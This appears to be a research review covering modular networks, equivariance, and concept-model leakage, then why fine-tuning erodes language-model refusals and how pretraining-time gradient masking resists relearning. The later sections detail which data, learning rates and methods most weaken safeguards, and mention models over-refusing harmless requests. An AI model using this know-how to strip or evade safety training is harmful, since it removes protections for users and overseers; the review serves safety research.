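Engineers often divide a network into modules in the hope that each will handle its own part of a task. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) tested whether this works in a network with two modules. Each module was recurrent (its neurons pass signals to one another over several time steps) and received an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to name one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. A module could do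 its share by recognising its own digit and receiving one bit of information indicating whether the other digit was odd or even.

The neurons inside each module were densely connected. The program allowed only a fraction p of the possible connections between modules in each direction. This limit applied throughout training, so connections could not grow back as they do after a mask is removed.

To describe how separate the modules were, Béna and Goodman used Q, a standard measure of modularity. It is the share of connections that lie inside modules, minus the share that random wiring would put there. With n neurons in each module, there are 2n² connections inside the modules and 2pn² between them, so the share inside is 1/(1 + p). Random wiring would put half of them inside. This gives

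Q = 1/(1 + p) − ½ = ½(1 − p)/(1 + p)

Q is 0 when every possible cross-connection is present and 0.5 when there are none. Lowering p from 0.1 to 0.01 removes nine-tenths of the cross-connections but raises Q by only 0.08, from ½ × 0.9/1.1 ≈ 0.41 to ½ × 0.99/1.01 ≈ 0.49.

They measured specialisation in three ways. First, they froze the trained network and trained a separate one to read each digit from a single module's activity. Second, they silenced a module and checked which digit became harder to read from the whole network. Third, they kept one digit the same, changed the other and checked how similar the module's activity remained.

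All three scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose the separate network reads a module's own digit with 91% accuracy and the other module's digit with 55%. Guessing gives 10%, so on a scale where guessing is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1, these are 0.9 and 0.5, and the difference is 0.4. If the other module gives the same accuracies with the digits swapped, the whole network scores 0.4.

With 25 neurons in each module, specialisation was weak even when Q was above 0.4, which counts as very modular. All three scores rose sharply only as Q neared its maximum. An earlier version of the study (2021) also concluded that modular wiring ensures specialisation only when the modularity is extreme.

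The number of connections left between the modules helps explain this. With 25 neurons in each module, Q = 0.4 leaves about 69 connections in each direction, and Q = 0.49 leaves about six. Each connection can carry many different values, so a handful could in principle transmit the exact digit one module received to the other. Accuracy also rose with more cross-connections, so the loss did not favour keeping the modules' knowledge separate. The same problem could affect a part of a language model reserved for hazardous knowledge, if the rest of the model can learn that knowledge too.

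Specialisation also depended on factors that Q does not measure. When both modules received both digits, module size mattered most, and the modules specialised once each had too few neurons to recognise both digits on its own. Specialisation was lower when the two digits were often the same, because a module could often infer one digit from the other. Specialisation could also change while the network processed a single pair of digits. With many cross-connections, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate.

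When each module had its own output, one module often made all the decisions while the other supplied it with information. The deciding module needed information about both digits, so it was scored as unspecialised, although Béna and Goodman point out that this is arguably a division of labour too. Their networks were also very small, and modules might specialise more on a harder task.

### Competition between groups of neurons

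A change to the loss can produce specialisation that wiring alone does not. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided a layer of 512 neurons in an image classifier into four groups. For each image, the program measures how strongly each group responds, keeps the strongest and sets the others to zero. It also converts the responses into a probability for each group and adds a term to the loss:

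routing loss = average entropy for single images − entropy of the average over all images

Entropy is zero when one group has all the probability and highest when all groups are equally likely. The first part therefore favours a clear choice for each image, while the second favours using all groups equally across a batch.

With two groups and two images, the routing loss is 0.325 − 0.693 = −0.368 if the first image gives the groups probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the second gives 0.1 and 0.9. If both images give 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 0.325 − 0.325 = 0. If both give 0.5 and 0.5, it is 0.693 − 0.693 = 0. Dividing the images between the groups therefore gives a lower loss than sending both to one group or giving the groups equal probabilities for each image.

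This term doesn't refer to the classes, but the groups still specialised in them. The table compares three networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The last column gives the mutual information between an image's class and the group that responds most strongly to that image. With four groups, this can't exceed 1.39.

| Training | Accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.036 |
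| Penalty that concentrates weights inside groups | 57.7% | 0.049 |
| Competition between groups | 57.8% | 0.649 |

The weight penalty made the structure more modular but hardly increased specialisation, which agrees with Béna and Goodman's result in a larger network. With competition, related classes shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance. The method also worked in a small vision transformer, where mutual information rose from 0.074 to 1.117 and accuracy fell by 0.4 points.

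The evidence that the groups do separate work is more mixed. Rossigneux and Haroun switched off one group at a time in a network with groups in two layers. In the first of these layers, accuracy fell by 22.4 points on the classes that mostly used the missing group and by 11.4 points on the rest, a gap of 11.0 points. The gap in an ordinary network was almost the same, at 10.6 points. Competition made a clear difference only in the second layer, where the gap was 18.2 points, compared with 6.8 in the ordinary network.

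The routing loss alone didn't make the groups independent. In a comparison run where all the groups stayed active during training, their responses still reflected the classes, but accuracy fell when the program later kept only the strongest group, because the groups had come to depend on one another. Silencing all but the strongest group during training prevents this. Rossigneux and Haroun applied the same rule during testing, so their results don't show whether the specialisation would survive without it.

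### How one pixel can break a symmetry

A network's rotation symmetry can fail because of a layer that its designers overlooked. Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023) studied networks with group convolutions, layers that are equivariant to quarter turns by design, in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*. But most image networks also shrink their grids of numbers, often by max-pooling, which slides a small window across the grid and keeps the largest value in the window at each position.

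Take a 3×3 grid and a 2×2 window that moves two pixels at a time. The window fits in only one position, the top-left corner. Here is a grid before and after a clockwise quarter turn:

```
before         after
9  0  0        0  0  9
0  0  0        0  0  0
0  0  0        0  0  0
```

The output is 9 before the turn and 0 after it. An equivariant layer would have given the same output both times, because a single number has no orientation. In a 4×4 grid, four windows cover every pixel, and a quarter turn only rearranges their outputs.

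Edixhoven and colleagues prove that the symmetry under quarter turns is exact only if every layer meets this condition:

(i − k) mod s = 0

Here i is the width of the grid, k is the width of the window and s is the number of pixels the window moves at a time. The condition means that the windows must fit with no pixels left over at the edge. It also applies to convolutions that skip positions.

Researchers trained a small network to distinguish an image from a quarter-turned copy of itself, which should be impossible for a network whose output is invariant to quarter turns. Its 3×3 filters moved two pixels at a time. The network succeeded perfectly with a 32×32 image, because the filters had 32 − 3 = 29 pixels to move across, which is not a whole number of two-pixel steps. With a 33×33 image, the distance was 30 pixels and the same design failed.

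The symmetry also weakened when the task didn't require telling orientations apart. During training on ImageNet, the equivariance error at first fell throughout a rotation-equivariant ResNet-18, but then rose rapidly in the last stage and levelled off above its value before training. Edixhoven and colleagues report that the symmetry also weakened on PatchCamelyon, a collection of tissue images with no natural upright direction, but in one place they describe the error as increasing and in another as decreasing. They also don't scale the error by the size of the features, so larger features could account for part of any rise.

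Accuracy on rotated images is better evidence. Edixhoven and colleagues changed only the input size, which determined whether the symmetry was exact or could be broken. They trained both versions on images in their original orientation, then tested them on the original test images and on all four orientations.

| Data set | Breakable, original | Exact, original | Breakable, all four | Exact, all four |
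|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 93.4% | 79.2% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.0% | 72.3% | 58.8% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet | 72.5% | 72.6% | 60.0% | 72.6% |
| PatchCamelyon | 87.5% | 87.4% | 86.7% | 87.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the breakable network gained 1.4 points on the original images but lost an average of 14.2 points across the four orientations. The original is one of those four, so the network's accuracy on the turned images was only about 74%. It still did better than an ordinary convolutional network, which has no built-in rotation symmetry and averaged 52.7% across the four.

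Breaking the symmetry can help because most photographs have a right way up. The sky is usually at the top, and an exactly invariant network can't use that. When the training data contained handwritten digits at every angle, the exact and breakable networks all scored about 96.9% on rotated digits. The leftover pixels did no harm there because treating orientations differently would have helped little on that data.

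### Concepts that carry extra information

Concept bottleneck models are meant to make a network's decisions readable. The first stage predicts named concepts, such as whether a bird has a red wing, and the second stage predicts the final answer from those concepts alone. A person can inspect the concepts and correct any that are wrong. The bottleneck stays in place throughout training because the second stage has no other input. But each concept unit usually outputs a number between 0 and 1, which can carry much more information than a yes or no.

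In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues measured this leakage with handwritten digits. They trained a first stage to predict whether a digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5, using only images of other digits, so the correct answer was always no. They then froze the first stage and trained a second one to predict from the first stage's two outputs whether the digit was odd or even. The true concept labels would allow only guessing, or 50% accuracy, but the second stage reached 69%.

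This was possible because the two outputs still varied slightly from image to image. A unit's output depends on how far an image is from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". It might be 0.02 for a 9, which resembles a 4, and 0.001 for a 0. Training the second stage was enough to exploit such differences. The first stage was trained without the odd-or-even labels, so its training did nothing to encourage the leak.

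When both stages train together, the task can also shape what the units encode. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model to answer "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but gave it concept units for only two of the numbers. They scored the model by AUC, the probability that a random "yes" case gets a higher score than a random "no" case, with ties counting as half.

With perfect labels for the two known concepts, the best possible AUC is 0.875. Half of the "yes" cases have exactly one of the two known numbers positive, and so do half of the "no" cases. A random pair of one "yes" and one "no" case is tied a quarter of the time, which lowers the AUC by 0.125. The model scored 0.999, so its two units must also have carried information about the third number. Adding a spare unit for the missing concept didn't solve the problem, because the unit didn't consistently learn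 that concept.

Ordinary test scores can fail to reveal a leak. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compared two models of simple three-dimensional shapes that both predicted the concepts and the final answer with 100% accuracy. They then replaced each model's concept outputs with the true labels and compared its accuracy with that of a final stage trained on true labels. One model matched it, while the other fell 67 points short. The only difference in their training was that the first model's loss gave the concepts ten times as much weight. The second model's final stage depended on fine differences in the concept outputs that the true labels don't contain.

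### Closing every route

The modules, the rotation-equivariant networks and the concept models all failed because information could still get through in ways their structural rules didn't cover. Those rules respectively limited the number of connections, tied the filters together and assigned one unit to each concept. A structural rule guarantees a function only if it prevents training from lowering the loss without that function.

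This is fairly easy for quarter turns, because the condition on window sizes is exact and an engineer can meet it by changing the input size. Concept models are harder, since any variation in a unit's output can carry extra information. Parisini and colleagues found that giving the concepts more weight in the loss reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) explain in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that leakage remains because the usual loss only requires each unit to predict its concept, which a unit that encoded the entire input could still do.

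To fix this, they add a penalty that pulls each unit towards one value when its concept is present and another when it is absent. For yes-or-no concepts, they use 3 and −3. Any other variation in the unit raises the loss. They also add random noise to the units, which makes small differences harder to read.

A stricter method is to round the concepts to yes or no and train the second stage separately on the true concept labels. The second stage can't learn to use leaked information, because its training data contain none. Parisini and colleagues measured almost no leakage in models of this kind. Training the stages separately isn't enough if the second stage learns from the first stage's unrounded outputs, as it did in the experiment with 4s and 5s.

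Closing the leak can make a model less accurate, because most lists of concepts leave out something the task needs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) therefore argues that some leakage is often necessary. On this view, a leak is benign if the model stays accurate and correcting its concepts still improves its answers. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes that this requires the model to keep all the information relevant to the task, and to keep the information about each named concept in that concept's own unit. The paper's training loss encourages benign leakage by including the model's error when every concept is set to its true value.

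*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that these conditions aren't enough. Correcting a concept can increase the model's error by any amount, even when the model meets the second condition exactly and comes arbitrarily close to meeting the first.

Correcting a concept can make a model's right answer wrong. Suppose a model adds the output of a concept unit to that of an extra, unnamed unit, and the right answer is 1. If the concept unit wrongly outputs 0, the extra unit may have learned to output 1 to make up for it. Correcting the concept to 1 then changes the answer from 1 to 2.

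In practice, people usually correct only a few concepts, but Espinosa Zarlenga's loss covers only the case in which all of them are correct. Verghese and colleagues add a penalty for any increase in error as the corrections are made one by one. Using both losses together made harmful corrections much rarer and much less harmful, with little effect on accuracy.

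## Why does ordinary fine-tuning weaken a language model's safeguards?

Ordinary fine-tuning weakens a language model's safeguards because refusal is learned in training rather than built into the architecture, and people who fine-tune a model on their own data rarely include examples that maintain it. No known symmetry protects refusal, so the invariance theorem can't be used to guarantee that it survives.

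Researchers have measured the loss of safeguards under unconstrained training more thoroughly than the loss of any other designed property. Some people remove safeguards on purpose, but training on harmless data can have a similar effect, which is harder to explain.

### What harmless data do to refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) published the first widely cited measurements in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two chat models for one pass through collections of everyday instructions and answers. GPT-4 then graded the models' replies to harmful requests. The table shows the share it rated most harmful.

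| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

The Llama runs used the officially recommended batch size and learning rate. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened the safeguards more. Safeguards against requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more consistently than others, perhaps because the original safety training covered these topics less well.

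In newer models, the loss of safeguards ranges from almost none to nearly total. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on Alpaca. They measured the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, and tested general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model and method | Unsafe answers before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU before | After 100 | After 5,000 |
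|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

With 100 examples, full fine-tuning took only 25 steps, but it also damaged the models more broadly. After 5,000 examples, the fully fine-tuned Llama model did little better than guessing on MMLU, so its lost refusals were partly a symptom of wider damage. General damage can't explain all of the lost refusals, because after 100 examples Qwen's MMLU score had fallen by less than 5 points while its unsafe answers had risen by 56 points.

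*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found almost no loss of safeguards on similar data. Wang, Hu and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune three recent models, including the same Llama 3.1 8B, on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. Afterwards, the models' average scores on one standard set of harmful requests were between 1.00 and 1.13 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. LoRA also did little harm in Guo and colleagues' runs with 100 examples.

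LoRA doesn't always preserve safeguards better than full fine-tuning. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on 100 random school mathematics problems. The harmfulness score of Qwen3-1.7B rose from 1.24 to 3.63 with LoRA and to 3.42 with full fine-tuning. Llama-3.2-3B started at 1.11 and ended at 1.10 with LoRA and 1.38 with full fine-tuning. So the same harmless problems can weaken safeguards much more in one model than in another.

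### How much of the loss survives better measurement?

Some of the disagreement is measurement noise. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested 150 saved versions of fine-tuned models on 440 unsafe requests. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, which controls the randomness in training. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model complied with 73% of the requests after one run and 82% after another.

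Testing the same model twice also gave different results, because a model usually chooses its words partly at random. Fine-tuned models' scores generally varied more than the originals' did. Increasing this randomness raised Llama's average score but had no clear effect on Mistral's.

A reply can also count as compliance with a hateful request without being harmful. Fraser and colleagues describe one such reply whose content was essentially harmless. As Llama complied with hateful requests more often, the average toxicity of its replies changed little.

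Even so, fine-tuning made the models substantially more compliant in every combination of model and data set. A nine-point spread between seeds is too small to explain a rise from 6% to 75%, but it can easily hide a difference of a few points between two remedies, especially if each was tested only once.

Training settings also explain part of the weakening. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and measured how often its replies to harmful requests lacked a standard refusal phrase. Better choices of learning rate, batch size and number of passes cut the share from 16.0% to 4.6%, with similar performance on ordinary instructions.

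They reduced it further, to 2.7%, by keeping a running average of the weights:

new average = m × old average + (1 − m) × current weights

Suppose m is 0.9 and fine-tuning immediately moves a weight from 0 to 1 and leaves it there. After ten steps, the average is only 0.65. The averaged model therefore stays closer to the original than the weights being trained, which the averaging doesn't restrict.

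Ordinary fine-tuning does weaken safeguards, but how much depends heavily on how people train the model. With gentle settings, fine-tuning on ordinary instructions may lower the refusal rate by a few percentage points. The much larger drops come mostly from harsher training. A good explanation has to account for both the small and the large drops.

### Is the new data too similar to the safety data?

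The content of the training data matters as well as the settings. Fraser and colleagues had a Llama model answer the questions in the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. This weakened its safeguards much less than training on the original answers did, and one pass through the Dolly version made the model slightly safer. Most of the loss therefore comes from the model learning to answer differently, not from the training procedure alone.

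Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, propose that safeguards are most fragile when the fine-tuning data resemble the data used to train the model to refuse. To test this, they trained some copies of a base model on the safety examples most similar to a later task, and other copies on the least similar. They measured similarity by comparing the internal activity that the examples produced in a model without safety training.

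After fine-tuning on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries, the low-similarity models gave fewer harmful answers than the high-similarity models in all eight comparisons, by 3.0 to 10.3 percentage points. But models trained on randomly chosen safety data fell between the two groups in only five of the eight.

The largest difference is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from a 13-billion-parameter model whose high-similarity version already gave about 6 points more harmful answers before fine-tuning, averaged over the tasks. The 7-billion-parameter versions were almost equal before fine-tuning, but their differences afterward, 3.0 to 7.3 points, are within the range that Fraser and colleagues found between random seeds.

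Kim and colleagues found contrary evidence. Of their three instruction sets, ORCA was the most similar to a collection of safety data, yet a model fine-tuned on it gave unsafe answers to at most 0.2% of harmful requests. This doesn't refute the idea, because all three similarities were tiny and the two studies measured similarity differently. Similarity probably has some influence, but it is a poor predictor by itself.

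One possible remedy is to mix refusal examples into the fine-tuning data. Hsiung and colleagues tried this on a model that gave 3.3% harmful answers before fine-tuning. Adding 3% safety data lowered the rate of harmful answers from 29.7% to 2.7% after training on SAMSum, but only from 32.3% to 21.7% after training on Alpaca. Also adding a secret phrase to the refusal examples, and later to users' prompts, lowered the Alpaca rate to 3.7%.

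Adding more safety data doesn't always make a fine-tuned model safer. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 safety examples into the Alpaca data used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of replies rated most harmful fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, but with 1,000 examples it was 22.1%. *AsFT* (2025) reports that methods of this kind work well only within a narrow range of learning rates.

### Do refusals depend on the first few words?

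A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each choice depends on the tokens before it, so a reply usually continues as a refusal if it opens with an apology and as an answer if it opens with a helpful phrase.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training works mainly by changing the first few tokens of a response. If so, fine-tuning on harmless instructions could easily undo it, because nearly every example trains the model to start answering straight away.

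Guo and colleagues tested this by making two fine-tuned Llama models begin each reply with a fixed apology, without changing any weights. Both models had received extra safety training before being fine-tuned on harmless data. Unsafe answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model trained on about 10,000 extra safety examples, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one trained on 256. The opening tokens matter a great deal, but many of the second model's replies still turned unsafe after the apology.

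*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* proposes limiting how far fine-tuning can move the probabilities of these tokens from their values in the original model. At the first step the probabilities have not yet changed, so the limit has no effect and the gradient is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. Early steps could therefore break the safeguard before the limit starts to work. To prevent this, the learning rate rises gradually over the first ten steps.

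### How can training reach safeguards that its first steps avoid?

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, found no conflict between the gradients for the new task and for safety on purely benign data, so such a conflict does not seem to explain why fine-tuning on that data weakens safeguards. The two gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.02, on a scale where 1 means they point the same way, 0 means they are perpendicular and −1 means they are opposite.

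Guo and colleagues also selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. After training on them, Llama 3.1 still gave unsafe answers 52.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples. Selecting examples with a second measure of conflict gave a rate of 66.7%. Conflict can make the damage worse, but fine-tuning can weaken safety substantially even when there is little conflict.

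This limits what gradient surgery can do for benign fine-tuning. When the task gradient opposes the safety gradient, the method removes the opposing part:

new task gradient = task gradient − (task · safety / |safety|²) × safety gradient

For example, if the task gradient is (2, −1) and the safety gradient is (0, 1), removing the conflict leaves a task gradient of (2, 0). Yi and colleagues report strong protection, but their main tests included harmful examples in the training data. Benign data produces little conflict to remove, so any benefit there would probably come mostly from another part of their method, which trains the model at every step to match the original model's responses to harmful requests.

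Springer and colleagues explain how training could damage safeguards even without an initial conflict. Their theory has three conditions:

- Refusals are highly sensitive to changes in a small number of directions in weight space.
- The first fine-tuning gradient almost entirely avoids those directions.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path of training towards them.

The second condition seems easy to meet. A random update to a model with 8 billion weights would have only about one eight-millionth of its squared length in any 1,000 chosen directions. The third makes this reassurance unreliable, as a network with two weights shows. Let *u* be a weight that matters for the new task, let *s* be one that matters for safety, and let the fine-tuning loss be

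L = −u − us

If both weights start at zero, the slope for u is −1 and the slope for s is 0, so the first step changes only u. But the slope for s is always −u, so s starts to grow as soon as u is positive. Under gradient flow, s is about ½t² early in training.

Now suppose that moving s damages the safeguard by 50s². The damage is about 0.00125 at t = 0.1 and 0.02 at t = 0.2, so doubling the training time makes it 16 times larger. Springer and colleagues prove more generally that, under their conditions, the damage grows early in training at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. A safeguard could therefore look intact for a while and then fail quickly.

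The experiments support only part of this theory. Springer and colleagues confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. They also found that, in fully fine-tuned models, weight changes usually overlapped more with those directions when the data had done more damage, but the overlap didn't predict damage from LoRA. They didn't measure the bending or test the fourth-power rate, because the calculations take too much computation for large models.

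They also argue that blocking a fixed set of sensitive directions will fail, because the directions turn as the weights change. Their main theorem proves only a weaker claim, that checking the first gradient isn't enough. The theorem covers training without any barrier, and in it they measure drift along the directions that were sensitive at the start and treat the turning as a small correction. In the two-weight example, holding s at zero throughout training would prevent all the damage.

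### Are the safety features still there?

A fine-tuned model may still detect that a request is harmful but no longer refuse it. Guo and colleagues call this broken routing, in which the internal features survive but the last layers no longer turn them into a refusal.

The best evidence that fine-tuned models haven't completely forgotten what a harmful request looks like is how few safety examples it takes to restore their refusals. Ten were enough to bring unsafe answers back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. A model that had completely forgotten would probably need more. But the general tests Guo and colleagues ran alongside this don't show whether the repaired models also started refusing harmless requests, which would make the recovery less impressive.

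Guo and colleagues also decoded each layer's activity as if it were the final output. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusing still rose through the middle and later layers, but the signal for complying rose earlier and ended higher.

One test copied the final layer's activity from the original model into the fine-tuned model as it began its reply, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This result is weaker evidence than it first appears. The choice of the first token depends almost entirely on the final layer's activity, so copying it was bound to restore most of the preference. Copying earlier layers had less effect, which is more informative because it suggests that the important changes happen late in the network.

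The second result is that, after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, refusals became 11.2 times as sensitive to changes in one of the last layer's matrices, compared with 1.2 times for answers to science questions. Guo and colleagues see this as the cause of the failure, but it could be a symptom. Their measure uses the squared slope of the log-probability of refusing, and this slope is small whenever refusal is nearly certain. In the simplest case, where a single score decides between refusing and complying, the slope is 1 minus the probability of refusal. If that probability falls from 99% to 90%, the slope rises from 0.01 to 0.1 and its square becomes 100 times larger. However, this wouldn't explain why the increase was concentrated in the last layers.

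Using another method, *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* finds that fine-tuning largely preserves the shape of a model's loss on harmful content, which similarly suggests that safety behaviour has shifted rather than disappeared.

If small changes in the last layers break the routing, limiting those changes should help. LoRA helped in the runs with 100 examples but protected Llama much less in those with 5,000. Guo and colleagues also tried ASAM, an optimiser that looks for weights where small changes barely affect the loss. After 100 examples, it reduced unsafe answers from 75.4% to 63.3% in Llama and from 63.6% to 32.7% in Qwen. After 5,000, it made little difference in Llama, and Qwen did slightly worse with it.

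### Can a model learn to stop refusing?

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests because they sound dangerous. Training a model to answer these requests teaches it to replace a refusal with an answer, and it may then do the same with harmful requests. Wang, Hu and colleagues call this safety offset learning.

Researchers found that training a model to answer harmless requests weakens its other refusals only if it initially refuses enough of those requests and can't easily tell them apart from others. Otherwise, it can learn to answer only those requests and keep its other refusals.

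One experiment tested this by training Llama 3.1 separately on two sets of harmless requests containing the same alarming words. Before training, the model refused 94% of one set and 91% of the other. In the first set, the words always appeared in the same place, so the model could learn to ignore them there. In the second, their position varied. The model failed to refuse 5% of harmful requests after training on the first set and 69% after training on the second. When the model had initially refused only a third of the harmless requests, training with varied positions left it failing to refuse just 11% of harmful ones. Each figure comes from one training run, but the difference between 5% and 69% is far larger than the usual variation between random seeds.

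Another experiment varied how often the model initially refused while keeping the underlying tasks and answers the same. As the initial refusal rate rose from 6% to 18%, 49% and 88%, the harmfulness score after training rose from 1.07 to 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. Training on the original requests gave a score of 1.00.

This explains why plain Alpaca data, which gives a model few refusals to unlearn, did almost no damage in the same study. It doesn't explain why 100 Alpaca examples did so much damage in Guo and colleagues' full fine-tuning runs. That damage probably came more from large weight changes, or from the model learning to start every reply with an answer. Safety offset learning may matter most when developers fine-tune a model to stop refusing harmless medical or security questions. They could limit the risk by including harmful requests with refusals in the same data, so that the model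 has to learn the difference.

### Do safeguards have weights of their own?

If refusals depended on a distinct set of weights, developers could freeze those weights and fine-tune the rest. There is some evidence for such a set. Springer and colleagues cite earlier work in which disabling a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safeguards, while disabling a random 3% had little effect. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method based on the same idea that strengthens safeguards using 800 training examples.

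Other researchers look for a direction in weight space instead of a set of weights. *AsFT* defines this direction as the difference between the weights of a model with safety training and a model without it. A model stays safe as its weights move along this direction but quickly becomes harmful if they move away from it. Penalising movement away from it during fine-tuning reduced harmful answers, and the penalty worked over a hundredfold range of strengths.

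This doesn't prove that the direction is special. In a model with billions of weights, almost any update is nearly perpendicular to any single direction. Penalizing all movement perpendicular to it is therefore close to penalizing all movement, which could help for the same reason as Kim and colleagues' gentler training. Applying the same penalty around a random direction would be a useful control.

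In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B during fine-tuning on 5,000 benign examples from Dolly. They compared the changes with a "safety direction", obtained by further safety training, and "danger directions", obtained by training on harmful data. The weights moved steadily along the danger directions but hardly at all along the safety direction, even as the model's safety score fell from about 5 to below 1. The fine-tuning therefore didn't simply reverse the safety training, and freezing the safety direction would have blocked almost none of this movement.

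The safety score dropped only from 5 to 4 while the weights made most of their movement along the danger directions, then collapsed as that movement slowed. This fits the idea that a model stays safe after small changes but fails once its weights have moved too far. It fits the fourth-power theory less well, because in that theory the movement speeds up.

Movement along a danger direction is also an unreliable sign of harm. Wang, Hu and colleagues compared weight updates from two kinds of harmful training with updates from training on ordinary Alpaca data and on harmless requests that the model had tended to refuse. The Alpaca updates had cosine similarities of 0.11 and 0.29 with the harmful ones. Training on the refused requests damaged safeguards far more, but its updates were only slightly more similar to the harmful ones, at 0.14 and 0.30. Much of the overlap may come from changes common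 to all fine-tuning, such as learning to give direct answers.

The evidence suggests that some weights and directions matter more than others for refusal, but not that protecting them would be enough to preserve it. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal score is higher than its compliance score, and a harmful request scores 5 for refusal and 3 for compliance. Freezing every weight that produces the refusal score keeps it at 5, but the model will still comply if fine-tuning changes other weights and raises the compliance score to 7. Guo and colleagues saw something similar in their fine-tuned model, where the refusal signal was still present but the compliance signal had become stronger.

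## Do safeguards built in during pretraining last longer?

Safeguards usually last longer if developers build them in during pretraining, at least when the aim is to keep a model from learning something. A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge it withholds, so even fine-tuning on harmless data can bring that knowledge back into its answers. A model that never learned the material has to be trained on it first. Anyone who can change the weights can do that, so researchers measure how much training it takes. Their result applies only to the method they tested and doesn't prove that the safeguard is permanent.

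### Confining a subject to its own weights

Gradient routing uses labels on the training data to decide which weights each example can change. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called selective gradient masking, which confines knowledge of a subject, such as biology, to a small set of reserved weights and deletes those weights after training.

In their main experiment, each layer had 32 attention heads and 4,096 feedforward neurons, and they reserved one head and 64 neurons for biology. What happened next depended on the label:

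| Training text | Weights used to predict the text | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Reserved only |
| Labelled as another subject | Ordinary only | Ordinary only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

For biology text, the program calculates the slopes for all the weights, then sets the slopes for the ordinary weights to zero before taking a step. For other text, it treats the reserved weights as zero during prediction, so the network learns to predict this text without them. At the end of training, it permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

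Suppose a network computes (w + r)x, where w = 0.2 is an ordinary weight and r = 0.1 is reserved for biology. A biology example has x = 1 and a correct output of 1, so the error is −0.7. With a learning rate of 0.1, r moves to 0.17 while w stays at 0.2. An example from another subject has x = 1 and a correct output of 0.5. Here r is left out of the computation, so the error is −0.3 and w moves to 0.23. Deleting r then leaves only w, which the biology example never influenced.

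An earlier version of gradient routing blocked the error signal inside the network instead. This disturbed the gradients of other weights and let biology text change some weights that were not later deleted. Shilov and colleagues found that models trained this way learned much less efficiently.

A deleted neuron's weights and bias are all zero, so with most activation functions they stay at zero even in unconstrained fine-tuning. But the model can still learn biology in its ordinary weights during fine-tuning.

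### What it costs to relearn biology

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. An automatic classifier had labelled 3.7% of the tokens as biology. They compared the masked model with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They trained a fourth model on all the data and then applied RMU, a method for removing knowledge after training.

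They then trained all four on biology until each predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model trained on all of Wikipedia:

| Method | Biology text needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

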